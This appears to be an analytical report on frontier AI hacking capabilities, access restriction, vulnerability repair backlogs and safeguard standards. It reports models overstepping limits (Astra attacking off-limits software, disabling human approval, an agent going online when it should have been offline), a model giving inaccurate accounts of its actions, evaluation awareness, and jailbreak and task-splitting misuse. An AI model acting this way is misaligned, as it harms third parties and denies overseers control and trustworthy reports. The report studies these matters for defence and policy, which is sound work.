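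Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside its scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block such activity. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because a weaker model might begin an attack but fail to finish it.

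The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In results OpenAI published in the system card on 3 September, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. In either case, "despite being told not to" applies only to the few attacks that followed the stricter wording.

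Clear instructions from the user can therefore prevent most of these attacks, at least in a simulation. But the user has to think of the boundary beforehand, and few people would think to tell a human contractor not to break into a stranger's software.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The requests are an improvement, because a person who read them could have refused. They would not help the parcel company's tester if she had gone home and left automatic replies on.

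### OpenAI's opposite result

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra stayed within its limits much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows these system card results alongside AISI's. Lower figures are better throughout.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits service during a very hard exploit task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
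| Looked for a way past a warning or access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in office tasks, with default instructions | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completed a simulated supply chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI built the test in the top row, *ExploitGym Honeypot*, after the Hugging Face intrusion. The test gives the model an extremely hard problem and places other services nearby that are easier to attack but not part of the assignment.

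Newer models have not always been better at staying in scope. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. This difficulty matters especially in security work, which is mostly about getting past obstacles.

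In November, OpenAI reported a much better result for GPT-6 Cyber, which it had trained to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model left its scope in 0.07% of graded runs on the honeypot test, or about 1 in 1,400, compared with 5.51%, or about 1 in 18, for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber didn't leave its scope in any run. At a rate of 0.07%, 100,000 customer tasks with equally good opportunities to overstep would still lead to about 70 violations, though ordinary tasks presumably offer fewer such opportunities.

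The November figures aren't directly comparable with AISI's. AISI tested the general model Astra, while GPT-6 Cyber had further training. OpenAI planted off-limits services next to the assigned task and counted any attack on one as a violation. AISI's targets were simulated public software projects, and its 29.2% figure covers only completed attacks, which could involve deceiving the developers. A model might learn to leave nearby services alone but still attack targets elsewhere on the internet. Astra's two results are consistent with this but don't prove it.

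Results on the honeypot test also depend on how OpenAI runs it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its 55.4% on problems OpenAI had picked for their difficulty, with reasoning set to the maximum. GPT-5.6-Cyber, from the same generation, scored 5.51% two months later, and the gap may be due to the test conditions as much as the models. The obvious next step would be to run AISI's simulation on GPT-6 Cyber.

### When a model recognises the test

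A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. It may leave OpenAI's honeypot alone because it is part of a test, which would make OpenAI's rate too low. AISI's rate would be too high if the model attacked because it recognised that the internet was simulated and nobody could be harmed.

AISI found that Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a simulation, and sometimes included correct observations of mistakes in the simulation. AISI could not tell how much this affected the model's behaviour. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found references to being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples of Astra's reasoning at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

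OpenAI tried to allow for models recognising tests by simulating past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. This is some of the better evidence that Astra has improved, but a model can probably recognise a test without writing that down. The problem also seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

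Models sometimes mistake real systems for simulated ones, so it would be little reassurance if Astra attacked only when it judged its surroundings to be simulated. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of scope. The model in Irregular's test made the same mistake and broke into a real website. Customers therefore need protection that works whether or not the model judges its surroundings to be real.

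### Keeping an agent within its scope

AISI thinks sandboxing and monitoring may be necessary in addition to a developer's standard safeguards. OpenAI recommends sandboxing, action review and human oversight for high-risk work with GPT-6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security. Customers have to operate most of these measures themselves.

| Measure | How it works | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent can reach only the systems it is testing | The customer, or whoever builds the test environment |
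| Narrow permissions | The agent gets only the accounts and keys that the task needs | The customer |
| Action review | A second model or a program checks risky commands before they run | The developer may supply it, but the customer has to set it up properly |
| Human approval | A person decides on steps that could affect outsiders or are hard to undo | The customer |
| Live monitoring | Software or staff watch the agent and can stop it | The developer on its own service, the customer on its own network |

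Isolation is probably the most dependable of these because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. It does rely on people setting it up correctly, which they failed to do in the tests that Irregular and Anthropic's partner ran. AISI later turned off the internet for a new simulated network attack. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that another set-up error gave the models more access inside the network than AISI had intended. The error did no harm outside the network because the models had no internet connection.

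Security teams can isolate an agent completely when it examines a copy of their software. They can't do that when it has to test a live website, but they can block its access to every address except the ones they have permission to attack. In the parcel company's case, this would have kept the agent away from the map supplier without anyone having to predict what it would try.

Narrow permissions limit the damage if an agent oversteps. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an automatic helper to run every hour. Astra gave the helper broader permissions than it needed and turned off the step where a person approves each action. Such cases were rare, with serious flags on 34 of 54,218 tasks, but they suggest that customers should keep the approval settings where the agent can't change them.

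Instructions about when to ask for approval help some models more than others. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which lists the situations when they must pause and ask the user. In the simulated office tasks, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised or harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Approval also depends on the user reading the requests, and someone who receives hundreds a day will probably start approving them out of habit. It therefore makes sense to reserve approval for steps that could affect outsiders or destroy data.

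Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it in time. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that should have been offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. AISI stopped its July runs within about an hour of its alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI has since started adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

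OpenAI now monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools. It also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so this monitoring may become less reliable. A developer that sees an agent attack the map supplier still can't tell whether the supplier agreed to the attack, unless the customer has said so.

Outsiders sometimes have to protect themselves. AISI's worst case ended without harm because a maintainer outside the test reviewed the code and rejected it. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK advises organisations to check contributors' identities more strictly and to keep their own agents off the open internet by default.

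A large security firm can run all these measures, but a technician at a town waterworks would struggle to run even a few. OpenAI's requirement that Daybreak Red customers connect from approved networks limits who can send requests to the model, but not which systems an agent can reach afterwards. To limit the agent's reach, an honest customer still needs a well-built test environment and someone on duty who can stop the agent.

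## Whether restricted access gives defenders useful time

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it kept the model from many honest defenders to give a few others more time. That trade makes sense only if attackers lack a similar tool for some months and the defenders with access use that time to repair their systems. But attackers may not need such a model, and defenders may find flaws without repairing them in time.

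### What attackers already do with AI

The best-known attack run largely by AI came before Mythos Preview. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a few. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive tests for a security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. Its output included passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

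The security company Sysdig documented another case in late May 2026, according to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence. Intruders targeted a flaw in Marimo, a tool for writing and running Python programs, that let outsiders run code on a machine without logging in. After breaking in, they used an AI agent. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, had added the flaw to its public list of actively exploited flaws on 23 April, so defenders had about a month's warning.

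Both cases support OpenAI's point that attackers don't have to wait for the newest models. The first happened before any model of Mythos Preview's class was available, and the second started from a flaw that was already public. Restricting a new model does nothing to prevent attacks like these. But neither case involved writing new exploits against well-protected software, the ability that worried Anthropic most.

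Two cases are too few to show how common AI-assisted attacks have become. Victims often don't disclose attacks, and a developer sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI wrote in April that criminals were already using AI to scale up their attacks, but its *Daybreak for frontline defenders* predicts that such attacks will become far more widespread "in the coming months".

Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic by 9 November, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a system for publishing websites. VulnCheck, which sells data about flaws, concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if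 defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them, and the count doesn't show which explanation is right.

### How soon attackers could have a similar model

Restricting access stops working once someone releases an open-weight model of similar strength, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI gave two open-weight models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. It then looked for closed models with similar results and compared the release dates.

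| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI estimated the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did poorly on the simulated network. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, partly because a model may get stuck there for lack of planning ability rather than hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so a determined attacker might get better results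 from them.

Safeguards hardly slowed the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, and the extra attempts may sometimes make up for a weaker model's lower skill.

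If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, gave a similar estimate of 5 to 7 months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Anthropic's forecast that month was 6 to 12 months, counted from June. Because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, its forecast implies a total gap of about 8 to 14 months.

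The estimates also concern different events. Anthropic predicted when many other companies would have such models, which they might or might not release with safeguards. AISI measured the gap between closed and open-weight models, which is closer to what defenders need to know because a single open-weight release would end the delay for attackers. However, the closed models AISI compared all came out before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that the gap did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat that spring's jump.

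Later tests suggest that catching up took longer for the hardest exploits. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, on *ExploitBench*, the set of browser flaws described earlier. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. It did not refuse to help develop exploits. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, MiMo-V2.6-Pro came closer to Mythos Preview but needed many more turns.

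Attackers who relied on open-weight models therefore probably went at least five months without a model equal to Mythos Preview. Restricting access accounts for only part of that time. If Anthropic had sold the model with safeguards in April, attackers would have needed a jailbreak to use its hacking skill, and some would have failed, so the restriction gained defenders time only against those who would have succeeded.

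### What defenders found

On 22 May, about six weeks after Project Glasswing launched, Anthropic reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each in their own software, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high or critical.

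By the autumn the total was far larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 have been rated high or critical so far. These numbers come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high if the partners who found the most flaws were the most willing to answer.

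Partners and developers can mean different things when they say they have "found" a flaw. It may be a possible flaw that a model has flagged, a bug that a person has reproduced, or a weakness that somebody has turned into a working attack. The table shows the furthest of these stages that each main group of findings is known to have reached.

| Search | Found | Confirmed | Repaired | Repair installed by users |
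|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners | Over 10,000 high or critical flaws by 22 May | At least 129,000 of all severities by July, by the partners' count | No total | No total |
| Anthropic's scans of open-source software | 37,966 candidates by 2 November | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms checked | 629 | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | 81 flaws | Rated high severity by Mozilla | Many, but no total | Unknown |
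| GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel | Exploits for 948 flaws | Working exploits, by OpenAI's account | No total | Unknown |

Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox. This is good evidence of the model's value to defenders, because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the severity of the flaws itself. Several generations of AI models had already searched the browser, but GPT-6 Cyber found flaws they had missed. It also proposed some of the patches.

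The 948 kernel exploits are harder to interpret because Help Net Security doesn't give the number of repairs. A working exploit is strong proof that a flaw is real, but it doesn't protect anyone until the kernel's maintainers repair the flaw. OpenAI had already reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges. At the time, OpenAI was still working with partners and open-source developers to report and repair them. The same post describes one completed repair, which Google made to a serious flaw in Chrome's V8 engine after OpenAI's researchers had checked and reported it.

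### How much of it they repaired

Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck in security was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, not finding them. Outsiders can see this only in the open-source part of its work, which Anthropic tracks on a public dashboard. Models first produce candidate flaws, then six outside security firms try to reproduce some of them and write reports on the real ones. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, for example when maintainers ask for them.

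The figures below show how the work progressed between May and November. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to an open-source security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
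| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, while maintainers repaired about 100. The backlog of unrepaired flaws tripled, even though the share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

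The backlog probably contains fewer serious flaws than its size suggests. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and warns that some may be false alarms. It may also have missed some repairs, since maintainers don't always announce them. On the other hand, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that went through this outside check. Some of the rest were duplicates or harmless in practice, but Anthropic says it hasn't yet told maintainers about many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

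The pace of reporting is partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. By May, some maintainers had asked it to slow down. At that time, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports.

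### The dispute over Anthropic's figures

VulnCheck judges the programme much more harshly. It counts only 217 repaired flaws because it uses Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, instead of the dashboard's total of 629. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the counts were 202 and 421 (Garrity, 2026, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers repaired 15 flaws over the next two months according to the ledger, and 208 according to the dashboard. Progress that autumn looks much better by the dashboard's count, but even that count is small compared with the number of findings.

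Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the 217 repairs as the result of Project Glasswing as a whole, which goes too far. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that only the open-source part is visible from outside, so the count leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products. The partners reported far more flaws than Anthropic's scans found, so most of the repairs may be missing from the public record.

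There is some evidence that partners repaired the flaws they found. Mozilla had fixed the 271 Firefox flaws found with Mythos Preview by the time Anthropic reported them in May. Anthropic also said then that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual. But Anthropic selected these examples, and it has not published how many of the 129,000 verified flaws the partners repaired.

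The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to this lack of detail in his *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He found it strange that so few flaws had patches and thought Anthropic was asking people to take its word. Anthropic has a good reason to hide the details of flaws that attackers could still use, but that reason doesn't apply to totals, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from knowing that partners had repaired, say, 60,000 flaws.

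Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic had found a similar drop in May. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. A large, unchecked count of serious flaws therefore shrinks by a third or more when people review it.

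Reports can be much worse when no person checks them first. VulnCheck examined the published results from OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a model's findings directly to maintainers who sign up. Of 34 reports sent to curl, the developers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had nine left to assess. Curl is an unusually well-checked program, so other projects may get better results. Still, each false report uses time that a maintainer could have spent on a repair. In OpenAI's programme *Patch the Planet* (2026), by contrast, security engineers review findings first and then help with the patches.

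### From a repair to a safer computer

A flaw that maintainers have fixed can remain dangerous for years on machines whose owners haven't installed the update. Anthropic wrote in June that a large part of the real harm in security comes from flaws that are public but patched on only some devices. Its dashboard includes a similar warning that a released patch may not be widely installed. Nobody has published how many of the flaws in the tables above have been fixed on the computers people use.

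More repairs also mean more updates to install. A large bank can test and install updates every day, but a technician at a town waterworks may have to wait for a quiet weekend, because a faulty update could stop the pumps. OpenAI notes that many such defenders have small budgets and old, complicated systems. A head start for software makers helps these defenders only after the makers have finished the repairs and the defenders have had time to install them.

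Defenders may also have fewer months than it seems, because several people can find the same flaw. VulnCheck reports that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, though much of this increase may only reflect late record-keeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had evidently found those flaws first.

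Anthropic gave such rediscovery as one reason for cutting its disclosure deadline for serious flaws. It also wrote that its old policy had assumed fixes move at human speed, and that they no longer do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) adds that Anthropic is holding serious reports already past the old 90-day deadline and giving the maintainers 30 more days before it publishes.

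Shorter disclosure deadlines put pressure on slow maintainers and let users protect themselves, for example by switching off a feature. They also give attackers the details of any flaw that is still unrepaired. Anthropic makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and agrees a timetable with the maker. These exceptions are sensible, but they mean that deadlines can't do much to speed up repairs where delays are most dangerous.

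Defenders can avoid some of this work by making flaws unreachable instead of repairing them one at a time. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to outsiders. After Anthropic's report, the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, put about 20% of its code out of reach of people who haven't logged in. This change protects against unknown flaws in that code as well as known ones, so a count of repaired flaws understates what defenders can achieve.

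### An illustrative model of the delay

The value of restricting access depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 flaws, and attackers will get a similar model from month 7 whatever the developer does. If the developer restricts access, the few defenders with the model repair 500 flaws a month for the first six months, and a larger group then repairs 1,500 a month. If the developer gives wide access from the start, defenders repair 1,500 a month throughout, but attackers can use the model immediately if its safeguards fail.

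Harm depends on how many flaws remain unpatched when attackers can exploit them. The calculation measures this in flaw-months, by adding up the unpatched flaws at the start of each month in which attackers can exploit them.

| Start of month | Unpatched, restricted access | Unpatched, wide access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9,500 | 8,500 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 8,500 | 5,500 |
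| 5 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| 7 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 5,500 | 0 |
| 9 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 0 |

With restricted access, attackers start in month 7, so the exposure is the sum of the last five rows, or 20,000 flaw-months. With wide access and safeguards that hold, only 1,000 flaws are left when attackers start in month 7 and none remain afterwards, so the exposure is 1,000 flaw-months. If the safeguards fail immediately, every row in the wide-access column counts and the exposure is 38,500 flaw-months.

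If *p* is the chance that the safeguards fail immediately, the expected exposure with wide access is 1,000 + 37,500*p*, which is below 20,000 when *p* is below about 51%. On these assumptions, wide access would be the better choice even with a 50% chance that the developer immediately loses control of the model's hacking ability.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row in the table below changes one assumption and keeps the rest fixed. Repairs under restricted access speed up when attackers get the ability.

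| Assumption | Restricted | Wide, safeguards hold | Wide, safeguards fail at once | Wide access wins if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 20,000 | 1,000 | 38,500 | 51% |
| Attackers get the ability from month 5 | 25,500 | 7,500 | 38,500 | 58% |
| Attackers get the ability from month 13 | 7,500 | 0 | 38,500 | 19% |
| Wide access repairs only 750 a month for the first six months | 20,000 | 13,000 | 61,750 | 14% |
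| Restricted access repairs 1,000 a month for the first six months | 7,500 | 1,000 | 38,500 | 17% |
| Both repair 1,500 a month throughout | 1,000 | 1,000 | 38,500 | Never |

A longer delay favours restriction, because even a slow group of defenders can finish most of the repairs before attackers arrive. But the speed of repair matters at least as much. If wide access only raises repairs from 500 to 750 a month, the safeguards have to be far more dependable to justify it. If it doesn't speed up repairs at all, wide access is at best as good as restriction, and it is worse if the safeguards have any chance of failing.

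Safeguards also don't have to last the whole six months for wide access to match restriction. In the basic version, if they hold for two months and then fail completely, both policies produce 20,000 flaw-months. If they hold longer, wide access produces fewer, because defenders have already repaired many of the flaws by the time the safeguards fail.

In the exposure model, safeguards that fail stop no attackers, but real safeguards tend to stop some. If a tenth of attackers got past them from the start and harm was proportional to their number, the exposure would be 4,750. Harm may not be proportional, though, because one skilled group can use a single exploit against thousands of organisations. Restricted access can also fail, as it did when outsiders got into Mythos Preview on its first day. If attackers had the AI model from month 1 while only a small group was making repairs, the exposure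 would be 72,500, the worst result in the exposure model.

The simplified calculation counts every flaw as equally dangerous, assumes that attackers can find all of them, and treats a repair as complete when the maker releases it. If users install updates slowly, all the exposures rise. New code also brings new flaws, so defenders never reach zero in practice.

### Whether wide access would speed up repairs

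The choice between restriction and wide access therefore depends heavily on whether giving more people the model would lead to more repairs. For open-source software, the evidence suggests it would not. Anthropic already has more confirmed flaws than it can report, and maintainers have more reports than they can handle. If thousands of new users searched the same projects, they would mostly add duplicate reports. This situation is close to the last row of the table, where wide access is never the better choice.

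Companies can repair their own code more easily, because they have paid staff and don't need to persuade a stranger to act. In the first three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is about 30 times as many as open-source maintainers repaired from Anthropic's reports in an average three weeks between late May and early November. Anthropic also attributes the difference to companies working on their own code. Wide access probably does speed up repairs for these companies.

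But those customers were using a model that anyone could buy, not Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, even if they miss the most sophisticated ones. A company with a long list of flaws from a public model gains little from a longer list until it has worked through the first. Wide access to the strongest model is most useful to organisations that have already worked through their lists, such as Mozilla, and developers would often choose them as partners anyway.

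Developers can also speed up repairs without giving out the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic let business customers have their code scanned by Mythos 5 and receive only the results. If such a service raised repairs under restriction from 500 to 1,000 a month, wide access would be better only if its chance of failure were below about 17% (see table).

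A service of this kind still leaves most of the repair work to people. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* quotes outside experts who also consider repair the bottleneck. Money for maintainers, help with testing patches, and engineers who can install updates at places like the waterworks would reduce the exposure under either policy without giving attackers anything. They may therefore be worth more than a few extra months of restriction or a few thousand extra accounts.

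## What would count as sufficient safeguards

In the repair calculation above, wide access could be the better choice even with a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail immediately, but under other assumptions any chance of failure was too high. How strong safeguards need to be therefore depends on the release. Developers and their critics use at least six tests of whether safeguards are sufficient, and a release can pass one and fail another.

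### The developer's own rule

The simplest test is whether the safeguards meet the developer's own rule for models of that capability. For a model rated High, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. OpenAI gives figures for what counts as severe harm, but not for how unlikely that harm has to be. The framework commits the company to choosing a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, so OpenAI may have internal numbers that the framework doesn't include.

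The critic ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard "super vague" and points out that the same words could apply to any level of dangerous capability. That is fair, although the framework is more specific about the evidence it requires. OpenAI's staff have to list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, match each one to safeguards, and report how well the safeguards work and what risk remains.

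Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, also relies on argument instead of a fixed pass mark. It recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. For models that could help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, making that argument will probably require safeguards that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Three other thresholds cover new kinds of these weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None of these four is about people using a model to hack, and none comes with a figure for how often safeguards may fail.

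Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests or protections will be needed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. Flexibility makes sense while the technology changes this quickly, but it makes it hard for outsiders to show that Anthropic has broken the policy.

A developer can change its own rule too. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions that took effect between 24 February and 26 May, and a fifth followed in July. Most of the changes were small, but the February rewrite was a larger one. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that the total risk from all developers matters more, and that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace. According to thezvi, the rewrite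 broke promises that people had relied on.

These rules can still have effects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face intrusion and the early results for Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. According to Axios, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and a significant number of research workloads had to stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.

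For a Critical model, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI paused only part of its work. The company may have considered this sufficient because it had not yet classified Astra as Critical, or because it had already specified the safeguards internally. Without a published Critical standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI followed its rule.

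### No meaningful uplift

Under the uplift test, safeguards are sufficient if someone who bypasses them still can't do more harm than they could with other available tools. Testers give the released model and the alternatives the same tasks, and try hard to bypass the released model's safeguards. Anthropic did part of this after the Amazon report, when it checked whether weaker models could find the same flaws.

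How much danger a model adds depends on which tools count as already available. When OpenAI decides which dangers to track, it compares a model with the tools of about 2021, before frontier AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The draft severity scale for jailbreaks compares a model with whatever exists now, including other AI models.

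Suppose a model can turn a published security patch into a working exploit overnight. In 2021, that took a skilled researcher days or weeks, so the model gives a lot of uplift compared with a 2021 baseline. If three other models on sale can do the same, it gives almost none compared with today's baseline. Today's baseline is better for deciding whether to withhold a particular model, because withholding this one would change little. The 2021 baseline is better for judging how dangerous the models have become together.

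With a moving baseline, developers can also use each release to justify the next. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but OpenAI could still relax its safeguards again if the other developer did.

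Developers can also understate the uplift by repeating their capability tests with the safeguards on. OpenAI calls this approach flawed in the framework's list of changes. A low score may show only that the model refuses people who ask openly. The same weakness applies to Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5 gave no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8.

### Breaking the safeguards costs too much

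Safeguards that experts can break may still be good enough if breaking them costs more than getting the same attack another way, such as hiring a hacker, buying an exploit, or running an open-weight model for longer. To apply this test, a developer needs to know the cost of breaking the safeguards and the cost of the alternatives. OpenAI's framework suggests some suitable measurements, such as how often testers succeed with a given amount of resources and how many accounts they can open before the company notices.

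In an illustrative case, an exploit costs $10,000 to buy. Finding a jailbreak costs $30,000, and each exploit written with it costs another $500 in computing.

| Exploits obtained | Cost with the jailbreak | Cost of buying them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,500 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $31,500 | $30,000 |
| 4 | $32,000 | $40,000 |
| 20 | $40,000 | $200,000 |

The jailbreak costs more than it is worth to an attacker who wants one exploit, but it pays for itself by the fourth exploit. The safeguards are therefore sufficient only if the developer blocks the jailbreak before an attacker has used it four times. This is why a universal jailbreak is much worse than a narrow one, even if both took the same effort to find.

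This test is weakened by the fact that attackers face different costs. A state agency may not mind spending $30,000, while a teenager who finds the jailbreak on a forum pays nothing for it. A better open-weight model can also make unchanged safeguards pass the test, because it gives attackers a cheaper alternative to jailbreaking.

### The benefit exceeds the harm

A developer could also compare the total expected benefit of a release with the total expected harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both reason partly in this way. Anthropic's policy provides for published Risk Reports that explain whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. OpenAI argued in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access would help defenders as long as that remained true.

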